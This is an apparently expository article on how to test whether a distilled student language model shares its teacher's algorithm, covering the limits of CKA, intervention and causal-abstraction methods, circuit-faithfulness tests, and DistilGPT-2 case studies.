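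CKA also depends on the number of inputs. If two unrelated layers each contain d neurons with independent random activity of equal variance, their expected score on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,536 neurons and 143 inputs, that is 0.91. The effect is smaller in real networks, whose activity is usually concentrated in fewer directions, but a high score from a few hundred inputs may still be partly due to the small sample.

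### Tests against known differences

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tests whether similarity measures respond to changes that affect what a model can do, but not to other changes. It compares CKA with projection-weighted CCA and the Procrustes distance. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the combinations of neurons that account for more of a layer's activity. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible.

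The first test compared pairs of BERT language models trained from different random starting weights. A good measure should rate corresponding layers of these models as similar. But under projection-weighted CCA, one model's seventh layer was further from the other model's seventh layer than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing one model's seventh layer closer to the other's seventh layer than to its own fourth or tenth.

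Ding and colleagues then deleted information from a layer by removing its principal components, the separate directions in which its activity varies, starting with those that varied least. They counted a deletion as detected once a measure gave a larger difference than it gave between models trained from two random starts. They also tested how accurately a linear probe could classify film reviews as positive or negative from the layer's activity. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

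| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss of more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Ding and colleagues explain this in the same way as the first worked example. The directions with the most variance dominate the score, so changes in the other directions hardly affect it.

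For a broader comparison, they took sets of representations and used the most accurate one in each set as a reference. They then checked whether the representations that a measure placed further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives some of the rank correlations for language models. A value of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the representations in exactly the same order as their differences in accuracy from the reference.

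| Differences between the representations | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, random start | Film reviews (probe) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components, random start | Film reviews (probe) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random seed for fine-tuning | Sentences that expose a word-overlap shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
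| Random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

No measure was best throughout, but the Procrustes distance was usually close to the best. The third row, which matters most for detecting shortcuts, compares 100 copies of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words. The similarity measures detected some sign of this shortcut even though they used only the ordinary sentences.

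A correlation of about 0.5 is still too weak to diagnose a single model. The measures were of little use in the last two rows, and the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.06 for image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures. These tests also use accuracy as the standard, so a measure would score no better for detecting that two equally accurate models use different algorithms.

### Memorised labels and shortcuts

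Other experiments compare models that must have learned different things because their training data differed. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced projection-weighted CCA in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* and ran an early experiment of this kind. They trained five image classifiers on correct labels and five on one shared set of random labels. Both groups fitted their training data almost perfectly, but the second group could only have done so by memorising it.

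The early layers were about equally similar in both groups, perhaps because any image classifier needs to detect edges. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels resembled each other more than the memorising networks did. The memorising networks were as different from each other as they were from the networks that had generalised. Morcos and colleagues conclude that each network memorised the labels differently. Projection-weighted CCA exaggerates the effect of random starting weights, but this can't easily explain the result, because the starting weights varied in both groups.

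A student can resemble its teacher without having generalised. The networks in this experiment trained independently, but a student can copy a teacher that has only memorised random labels, as Behrens and Zdeborová's linear students did.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, turned this kind of comparison into a benchmark of 24 similarity measures. It has six tests, covering models that process language, images and graphs (networks of linked items). Two of the tests bear directly on memorisation and shortcuts:

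- In the random-label test, groups of five models train on the same inputs with different proportions of random labels.
- In the shortcut test, groups of five models train on data with an added feature that gives away the correct label always, sometimes or no more often than chance. The measures then compare the models on test data in which the added feature is random.

In both tests, a good measure should give pairs from the same group higher similarity than pairs from different groups. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every different-group pair. Random guessing would score about 0.44 with two groups of five, and less with more groups. These are the results for one model and dataset of each type.

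| Measure | Random labels: graphs | Random labels: language | Random labels: images | Shortcuts: graphs | Shortcuts: language | Shortcuts: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
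| Jaccard similarity | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Difference between similarity tables | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

Jaccard similarity measures how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between the two models. The measure in the last row directly compares the two tables of similarities.

Most of these measures separated the shortcut groups perfectly or almost perfectly on images, but none of the 24 scored above 0.64 on language. Of the measures in the table, only the one that compares similarity tables directly detected random labels well in all three cases, but it detected shortcuts poorly in language and images.

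Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation for language models, Jaccard similarity for image models, and nearest-neighbour measures for graphs. They also found that, on the language and graph examples, CKA correlated more closely with differences in individual predictions than with differences in accuracy. For BERT, the correlations were 0.48 and −0.06 respectively.

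Given these results, a suitable measure may show whether a new model more closely resembles control models trained with a shortcut or those trained without it. A single score, with no controls to compare against, can't show this. The benchmark also compares only the final hidden layers of models with the same architecture, whereas a student is often smaller than its teacher. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully control what their models learn.

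### What distillation studies add

Real language models also have something like the unusually high-variance feature in the worked examples. *Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter student with several possible teachers before any distillation. It used 24,568 positions in the same texts, so a shortage of inputs is not a serious problem. With three separately developed 7-billion-parameter teachers, CKA fell to about 0.12 in the thirteenth of 28 layers.

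Fang and colleagues then set the most active 1% of dimensions in each layer to zero, which removed 15 of the student's 1,536 dimensions and 36 of each large teacher's 3,584. The lowest scores rose to between 0.43 and 0.45. The dip in the middle layers remained, so those few dimensions did not cause all of it, but they strongly affected its size. The effect was different for three teachers that shared the student's origins, where the lowest score moved from the final layer to an earlier one.

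Before the change, those three related teachers had average CKA scores of 0.987 to 0.992 with the student over the first 25 layers. If a study measured CKA only after distillation, similarity that was there from the start might be mistaken for an effect of training. The study would also need to measure the same student before distillation and compare the two scores.

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares students before and after distillation. In eight training runs, CKA stayed at or above 0.985 in every layer, although the students closed between 13% and 95% of the performance gap with their teachers. In the most successful run, CKA never fell below 0.9999, even though the student's score for following instructions rose from 31.0% to 40.9%, a gain large enough to matter to users.

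Zhao and colleagues caution that high CKA "does not show that the teacher's behavior has been reproduced". Some of their comparisons used only 143 prompts, which may have pushed the scores closer to 1. But the models' weights changed by less than 0.1% in every run, which also suggests that most of the students' internal activity stayed the same.

### Rotating a proposed mapping

To claim that a student uses its teacher's algorithm is to claim that parts of the student correspond to parts of the teacher. For instance, a direction in the student's activity might play the role of the carry in the teacher's. CKA compares two whole layers with a single score and doesn't identify which direction in one corresponds to which in the other.

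*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates the problem using four pairs of layers from Pythia language models of different sizes. For each pair, the researchers fitted a linear map that predicted the larger model's activity from the smaller model's. They then made false versions of the map, for example by applying a random rotation to its output, and checked which tests rejected them.

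They scored each map's predictions on new text with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average, and negative for worse ones. They also tested each map by intervention. They changed the smaller model's activity at one position in a text, used the map to make the corresponding change in the larger model, and measured how strongly the effects on the two models' predictions correlated. The table shows the medians over the four pairs.

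| Proposed correspondence | R² | CKA | Correlation between effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Fitted map with a random rotation | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Map fitted after shuffling the pairs of activity | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Map to an untrained model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The rotation ruined the map but left CKA at exactly 0.61. This was predictable without an experiment, because the formula for CKA contains only the two models' activity, so changing the map can't change the score. The result is a warning against using CKA to support a claim it doesn't test. It doesn't show that CKA measures similarity badly, and CKA did give a very low score when one model was untrained and the representations really were different.

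With a threshold of 0.5, CKA would have accepted 12 of the 20 false correspondences. R² would have accepted two, and the intervention test rejected all 20 while accepting all four fitted maps. Much of the improvement over CKA came from testing the map's predictions, but only the intervention tested whether corresponding activity had corresponding effects. The same tests on models of protein sequences gave similar results, and rotation again left CKA unchanged.

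### What a score implies about an algorithm

Modular addition makes it possible to calculate how CKA scores relate to algorithms. Suppose several idealised networks place the numbers on circles of equal size, one for each frequency they use, and CKA is computed over every possible input. Some are Clock networks, which multiply cosines and sines to add the angles of the two numbers. Others are Pizza networks, which use the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on each circle.

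| Networks | Activity compared | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two Clocks with no frequencies in common | Embeddings of the numbers | 0 |
| Two Clocks with five frequencies each, two of them shared | Embeddings of the numbers | 0.4 |
| A Clock and a Pizza with the same frequencies | Embeddings of the numbers | 1 |
| A Clock and a Pizza with the same frequencies | Representation of the sum | 0.81 |

The two Clocks in the first row score 0 even though they follow the same steps, because they use different frequencies, and waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers. The Clock and the Pizza in the third row score 1 because they start from the same circles and differ only in their later steps. After they combine the numbers in different ways, they still score 0.81. The Pizza's representation of the sum is the Clock's multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and the score is the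 square of this factor's average divided by the average of its square, which is 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

A high score therefore shows that the strongest patterns of activity in two layers are alike on the inputs tested, so it is reasonable to look in the student for quantities already found in the teacher. A high score is only weak evidence that the models share an algorithm, since models with different algorithms can also score highly, and it is no evidence that the teacher had an algorithm. A score of exactly 1 would mean that a linear probe could read the same information from both layers, which even a score of 0.99 doesn't guarantee. Even with a score of 1, the models' later layers might use that information differently.

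A low CKA score shows that the strongest patterns differ, or at least that a few very active dimensions do. The student may have failed to learn an algorithm, but it may also have learned a different correct algorithm, or the same one with different frequencies or extra features that it ignores. A score much lower than those of control students trained in the same way is a good reason to investigate the layer. But a low score can't rule out the algorithm, because CKA doesn't measure any of the algorithm's intermediate quantities.

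## Testing by intervention whether a model uses a proposed algorithm

An algorithm specifies what its output would be if an intermediate quantity had a different value. In the school method of addition, 27 + 45 would give 62 instead of 72 if the carry were 0. Researchers can change a model's internal activity while it runs and check whether its output changes in the same way. The simplest interventions show only that a part of the model matters for a task, while more demanding ones test which quantity that part represents.

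### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a component's activity with an uninformative value and measures how far the model's performance falls:

effect of H = m(M) − m(M with H ← h₀),

where M is the model, H the component, h₀ the replacement value, and m a score such as accuracy or the average logit difference. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses its activity on another input chosen at random.

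A large effect from ablating a component shows that the model depends on it, but not what it does. Suppose a component's activity is 5 on every input, and a later layer has learned to subtract 5. The component carries no information about the question, yet setting its activity to 0 could ruin every answer. Mean ablation, which replaces the activity with its average, would change nothing. A small effect is also ambiguous, because another component may do the same job.

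Activation patching replaces the activity with a value from a specific second input. For example, a researcher can run a model on 27 + 42 while giving one component the activity it had on 27 + 45. If LD is the logit of "72" minus the logit of "69", the share of the difference that the patch restores is

R = (LD after the patch − LD on 27 + 42) / (LD on 27 + 45 − LD on 27 + 42).

If LD is 4 on 27 + 45, −4 on 27 + 42 and 2 after the patch, then R is 6/8, or 0.75. The component therefore encodes much of the information that distinguishes the two questions. But changing 45 to 42 changes the last digit, the sum of the units and the carry, and we can't tell from R which of these the component encodes. Patching the second number's embedding would give an R of 1 even if the model used a lookup table. Early-layer patches in the database-query experiment had much the same weakness.

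Path patching changes only what one component sends to one later component, while the rest of the model receives the original activity. If an attention head affects the answer only through the MLP in layer 10, patching that route should have the same effect as patching the whole head, and patching the head's other routes should have no effect. Researchers can use path patching to test each connection in a proposed circuit.

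### Keeping a circuit or removing it

To test a whole circuit C, researchers can ablate everything else and see whether C is sufficient for the task. They can also ablate C and see whether it is necessary:

sufficiency = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
necessity = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(C) is the score with only the circuit intact, m(M∖C) is the score with only the rest of the model intact, and m(∅) is the score with everything ablated. If these scores are 81%, 18% and 10%, and the full model scores 90%, the circuit's sufficiency is 0.89 and its necessity is 0.90. Restricted loss and excluded loss apply the same idea to waves in a network's logits.

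Tests of sufficiency and necessity can give very different results. If a model computes the carry twice and needs only one copy, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. Two components that work only together are each necessary but not sufficient. The full model trivially passes both tests, so a circuit that passes them is informative only if it is much smaller than the full model.

A small circuit can be sufficient and still not follow an algorithm, like the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found.

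Papers use "faithfulness" for several different quantities, which can give very different impressions of the same circuit. For example, if a model and its circuit each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly but miss a different ten, they have the same accuracy but give the same answer on only 80 questions.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Circuit's score as a share of the model's | 100% |
| Difference between the two scores | 0 |
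| Questions on which both give the same answer | 80% |
| Circuit error | 20% |

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers. Circuit error does not measure causal faithfulness, which is the extent to which interventions on a model's internals change its output as a proposed algorithm predicts.

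### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses a particular intermediate quantity. Suppose a network has learned to output the last digit of a + b + c, where a, b and c are digits. The proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b, then adds c, dropping any tens at each step. A researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activity that supposedly carries S with the corresponding activity from a run on a source input, (4, 5, 0).

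| Run | S | c | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (1, 2, 3) with S from (4, 5, 0) | 9 | 3 | 2 |

If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change from 6 to 2. Ignoring the swap would leave the answer at 6, and switching completely to the source question would give 9. A lookup table with a separate entry for each of the 1,000 questions has no intermediate sum to swap, so there is no reason to expect a 2.

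The same pair also distinguishes this algorithm from one that adds b and c first. That algorithm's intermediate sum is 5 for both inputs, so swapping the sums would leave the answer at 6.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (1/N) Σ [M(base, H ← H(source)) = A(base, S ← S(source))].

M is the network, A the algorithm and N the number of pairs, and each bracket counts as 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. The score needs a baseline, which is the score a swap would get if it had no effect. With random digits, S is the same for both inputs in 10% of pairs, so the baseline is 10%. For a yes-or-no quantity such as the carry, it is about 50%.

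The choice of activity to swap also matters. Swapping the inputs a and b would give 2 in any network that answers correctly, including a lookup table, because it is the same as giving the network the input (4, 5, 3). A hidden layer that only stores a and b side by side would pass for the same reason. To show that the network has already added a and b, researchers also need to check that the activity is nearly the same for other pairs with the same sum, such as 8 and 1.

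### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the theory behind these tests. Geiger and colleagues treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a matching translation ω of interventions, such that

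τ(result of the network under intervention i) = result of the algorithm under intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i under consideration. In the example, changing the network's activity and then reading off S and the answer must give the same result as changing S in the algorithm. IIA estimates how nearly this holds for the final answers.

In the strictest version, each variable in the algorithm has its own separate group of neurons. Trained networks usually spread a quantity over many neurons that also carry other quantities, so researchers first apply an invertible map φ to the layer's activity h. They swap some of the resulting coordinates and then convert back:

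h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with the coordinates for S taken from φ(h_source)).

In distributed alignment search, φ is a rotation. Researchers keep the network's weights fixed and train the rotation so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. They then measure IIA on new pairs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a case in which the rotation was necessary. A network received two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the pairs were alike, with the objects either matching in both or differing in both. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier research had found no separate groups of neurons that carried these two results, but rotating the layer's activity revealed both results.

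### Why any algorithm can fit any network

Because researchers train the map to make the network match the algorithm, the match might come from the map instead of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is a serious problem. If φ can be any invertible map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

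1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. No layer has exactly the same activity for two different inputs.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activity would make the rest of the network give each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
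5. The network answers the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third could fail in a language model with a very large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that it rarely does.

The proof works by building a map that does the algorithm's work. Suppose the three-digit network is really a lookup table:

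1. The network has a different pattern of activity for each of the 1,000 questions. The map φ gives each pattern a different number in every coordinate, so any one coordinate is enough to identify the question.
2. One coordinate stands for S. On (4, 5, 0), its value identifies that question, and so also determines that S is 9.
3. A researcher copies this coordinate into the run on (1, 2, 3). One coordinate now identifies (4, 5, 0) and the others identify (1, 2, 3), which is a combination that no real question produces.
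4. To continue the run, φ⁻¹ has to turn the combination back into a pattern of activity. Since no real question uses it, φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused pattern. The algorithm's answer for this combination is 2, so φ⁻¹ chooses a pattern that makes the network answer 2.

There are always enough unused patterns, because real-valued activity allows uncountably many patterns and the construction needs only countably many. The same steps work for each layer in turn. The network then passes every interchange test, even though all the addition happens in the map. With a different map, the same network would also pass the tests for an algorithm that adds b and c first.

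The experiments show that researchers can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one binary variable, recording whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also matched the algorithm to models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that had finished training without learning the task.

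These models don't meet the fifth condition, so the problem also occurs where the theorem doesn't apply. IIA measures only answers after a swap, and the map can produce correct answers that the model never gives by itself.

On the task with two pairs of objects, the learned maps scored over 80% on an untrained network. But they scored only about 50%, even on a trained network, when the algorithm's only variable was a copy of the first object. A map could fit this algorithm with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but with no more than 55% on 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it or that a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

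### Restricting and testing the map

The most direct reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a linear map rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's own accuracy, and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% both before and throughout training.

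But a linear map can miss a quantity that the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, with a direction giving each symbol's identity and the size of the activity giving its position. They knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but this may partly be because most researchers look only for linear ones. Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma in choosing a map, because no principled rule determines how complex it may be.

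Testing on new kinds of input avoids some of this difficulty. In the main experiments with names, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. The new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, although both had previously scored 100%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one model size.

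In their published response, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map lets researchers control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that such a match explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do in new cases.

Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we explain this by saying that the child judges each pair and then compares the judgments. This explanation predicts that a child who can tell up from down will also succeed with a pair of arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence for language models, in which variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

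They also stress that the maps the theorem guarantees exist were hard to learn. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but not for the language task, where the maps reached 100% on untrained models. Their point about prediction is stronger, because a map that fails on unfamiliar questions can't help anyone predict how a student will answer them.

### False matches with linear maps

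Even linear maps can make a network appear to use a quantity that it ignores. Suppose one direction in a layer's activity, d, is +1 when the units of a sum carry and −1 when they don't, but later layers make no use of it. Another direction, s, has nothing to do with the carry, but raising it by some amount raises the model's answer by the same amount. A linear map can keep d as one coordinate and use v = s − 5d as the other. If a researcher swaps d and holds v fixed, s has to change as well:

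s_new = s_base + 5(d_source − d_base).

For example, suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which involves a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. The swap lowers s by 10, so the model answers 81, as the school algorithm predicts, even though the model's computation never uses d. With 3.5 in place of 5, the same method would make the carry appear to be worth 7.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such false matches parasite features. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another can steer the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

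They found a probable case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Earlier researchers couldn't locate the carry with rotations. Sutter and colleagues added a small linear step affecting only two dimensions, and swaps then changed the tens digit largely as the carry algorithm predicts. But when they removed those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%.

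Adding the units digits produces a carry in 45% of random two-digit sums, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have made far more mistakes. The result is strong evidence that the model didn't depend on those dimensions, but it isn't proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

In a second test, the researchers used a deliberately false rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. No competent model of English follows this rule, yet they found a map in Pythia 1B under which swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb. When they plotted the two dimensions the map used, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary agreement in number between subject and verb, the two directions could line up.

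Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a related "interpretability illusion", which Sutter and colleagues treat as a special case. In this illusion, the direction that steers the output is dormant, meaning that activity along it doesn't differ between ordinary inputs and affects the answer only when a patch activates it. The patched activity is therefore unlike anything the model produces naturally. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so intervening on those directions is not necessarily misleading.

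Checking whether patched activity looks natural would help expose a dormant direction, but it may miss other parasite features. Their steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs, so the patched activity may resemble the model's normal activity on other questions. An ablation test adds independent evidence because it checks whether the model relies on the supposed quantity when no activity is swapped in.

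### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass the same tests, even without an elaborate map. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

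Their XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could search it exhaustively. They found:

- many circuits with an error of zero
- several valid interpretations of the neurons in a single circuit
- two different algorithms with an IIA of 100%
- several places in the network where each algorithm fitted perfectly.

XOR has only four possible inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source. The three-digit task has a million pairs, each of which could rule out a wrong explanation, so the XOR results may exaggerate the problem for richer tasks. But larger networks also contain far more possible circuits, too many for anyone to search them all.

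*Poking and Editing the Circuits*, a post about another small XOR network, reports that comparing inputs and outputs could not settle which of the two best circuits explained the network better. Some circuits also behaved like the network on one range of inputs but diverged from it on another. The next post in the series, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports that interventions helped identify the better explanation.

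A single algorithm can also be matched to a single network in several ways, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. To establish that, researchers have to assign each variable its own part of the network and test the assignment.

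More than one explanation of how a student model works may pass an intervention test. If they all have the same steps but locate them in different parts of the model, a researcher can still say that the student uses that algorithm, but may not know which neurons to monitor or edit. If two different algorithms pass, the researcher can't yet say which one the student shares with its teacher.

### Choosing the ablation and testing the circuit

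A circuit's score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which such experiments often vary and examines three published circuits. The task of naming the person who receives the mango illustrates one of them. If researchers replace activity with its average over sentences that all call for a name, the average still indicates that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to choose between the two people. Zero ablation and averages over ordinary web text remove that information, so the circuit must also make the model produce a name. A circuit that passes with one method may therefore fail with another.

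Researchers must also choose the threshold for a pass. Requiring a circuit to keep 95% of the model's score will usually produce a larger circuit than requiring 90%. Plotting the score against circuit size avoids picking a single threshold, but someone still has to decide how well a small circuit must score.

Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria when they studied how GPT-2 handles sentences like the one about the mango. If F is the score on the task, M the model and C the circuit:

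- C is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M).
- C is complete if F(C∖K) stays close to F(M∖K) whichever set K of the circuit's components researchers remove from both.
- C is minimal if, for every component v in C, there is some set K whose removal makes v matter, so that F(C∖K) differs clearly from F(C∖(K ∪ {v})).

Testing for completeness can reveal duplicate components that the proposed circuit leaves out. Suppose a model has two heads that each compute the carry, and the circuit contains only one of them. The circuit can be perfectly faithful, but it isn't complete, because removing that head breaks the circuit without harming the full model. A full check is rarely practical because it requires testing every subset of the circuit's components, and a circuit with 20 components has about a million subsets.

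In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi and colleagues build on these criteria and evaluate circuits with statistical hypothesis tests. Such a test measures how surprising the results would be if a null hypothesis were true, for example that the circuit is no better than a randomly chosen circuit of the same size. If the circuit outscores 99 random circuits, the probability of that under the null hypothesis is 1 in 100.

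The meaning of a result depends on the null hypothesis. Most random circuits perform very badly, so beating them is easy. Matching the full model is much harder, and with enough data a test will reject the null hypothesis that the two perform equally well even if the circuit keeps 99% of the model's score. Researchers therefore need to report the size of the difference as well as its significance. These tests concern which components a model needs, so a circuit can pass all of them whether it adds with a carry or with a bag of heuristics.

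## Distilled language models on which the measures disagree

Hugging Face distilled DistilGPT-2 from the smallest version of GPT-2. The student has six layers and 82 million parameters, and the teacher has 12 layers and 124 million. Both have 12 attention heads in each layer, so researchers can compare them head by head. Two groups have done this, and their accuracy, similarity and intervention results often support different conclusions.

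### One student and two tasks

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared the two models on two tasks for which earlier researchers had found circuits in GPT-2. In the name task, as in the sentence about the mango, one of two people gives something away and the model has to name the other. In the year task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Each task had 1,000 prompts.

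| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the name task | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Average logit difference, right name minus wrong name | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Accuracy on the year task | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Total probability of all later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Perplexity on short stories | 11.5 | 17.6 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | 33.0 | 49.3 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 17.6 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 17.6 equally likely tokens.

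Guessing between the two names would give 50% accuracy, so the student chooses the wrong name more often than it would by chance. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may tend to output whichever name appears more often, since these sentences mention the giver twice, but they did not test this.

On 1,000 short stories, the mean CKA between student and teacher layers was 0.921 when the layers were paired by relative depth, so that the student's last layer went with the teacher's last layer. It was 0.752 when they were paired by number. The difference was largest in the late layers, which scored 0.790 when paired by relative depth and 0.314 when paired by number.

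Neither score can explain why the student fails on names but does fairly well on years, because the same score applies to both tasks. The measurement was also poorly suited to finding the failure, since it used stories instead of the task's own prompts and averaged each layer's activity over all the tokens in a story, although the model chooses a name at one position. The student's perplexity is about 50% higher than the teacher's, which gives some warning but doesn't show which abilities have suffered, whereas a simple accuracy test on names reveals that failure directly.

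Interventions were more useful on the year task, where accuracy alone is weak evidence. A model that always answered "99" would be right almost every time without comparing any years. To test whether the first year mattered, Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran each model on a prompt with a corrupted year and restored one head's activity from the original prompt. In the student, restoring head L0H1 (layer 0, head 1, counting from zero) recovered 52% of the lost probability, and restoring L1H5 recovered 47%. The teacher's figures were 61% and 56%. The student's percentages are approximate because the calculation uses the same total loss, 0.547, for both models, and that value is unlikely to be exactly right for both. Even so, the student's answers clearly depend on the first year.

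The evidence about how the student compares the years is less direct. In GPT-2, head L9H1 helps make the comparison. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved this mechanism to the student's L4H1, because the two heads' attention patterns have an average correlation of 0.945. But they did not ablate or patch L4H1, and heads can have similar attention patterns without having the same function. On the name task, the attention pattern of one teacher head that copies the right name had a correlation of 0.65 with a student head's, yet the student head attended slightly more to the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they have not verified the whole chain of steps from reading the year to choosing an answer.

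### Greater reliance on single heads

Haskins and Adams studied the same two models on number sequences. Each prompt gives four numbers in sentences such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2.", and the model has to supply the fifth. Haskins and Adams measured the logit of the right number minus that of the last number in the prompt. This difference averaged 6.11 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student, so both models can do the task.

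They then ablated individual heads by replacing each head's activity with its average on corrupted prompts. The table shows the resulting fall in the logit difference.

| Role of the head | Fall in the teacher | Fall in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Carries the numbers to the last position | 42% | 73% |
| Helps produce the next number | 35% | 78% |
| Detects repeated items | 28% | no such head found |

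The student depends much more on each of these heads than the teacher does, probably because it has fewer others that can perform the same function. Haskins and Adams found the same tendency in DistilBERT, a student of BERT, and in a 4-billion-parameter student of Llama 3.1 8B. Across all heads and MLPs, ablating one component reduced the student's performance 4.0 times as much as the teacher's in the GPT-2 pair, 2.7 times in the BERT pair and 2.6 times in the Llama pair.

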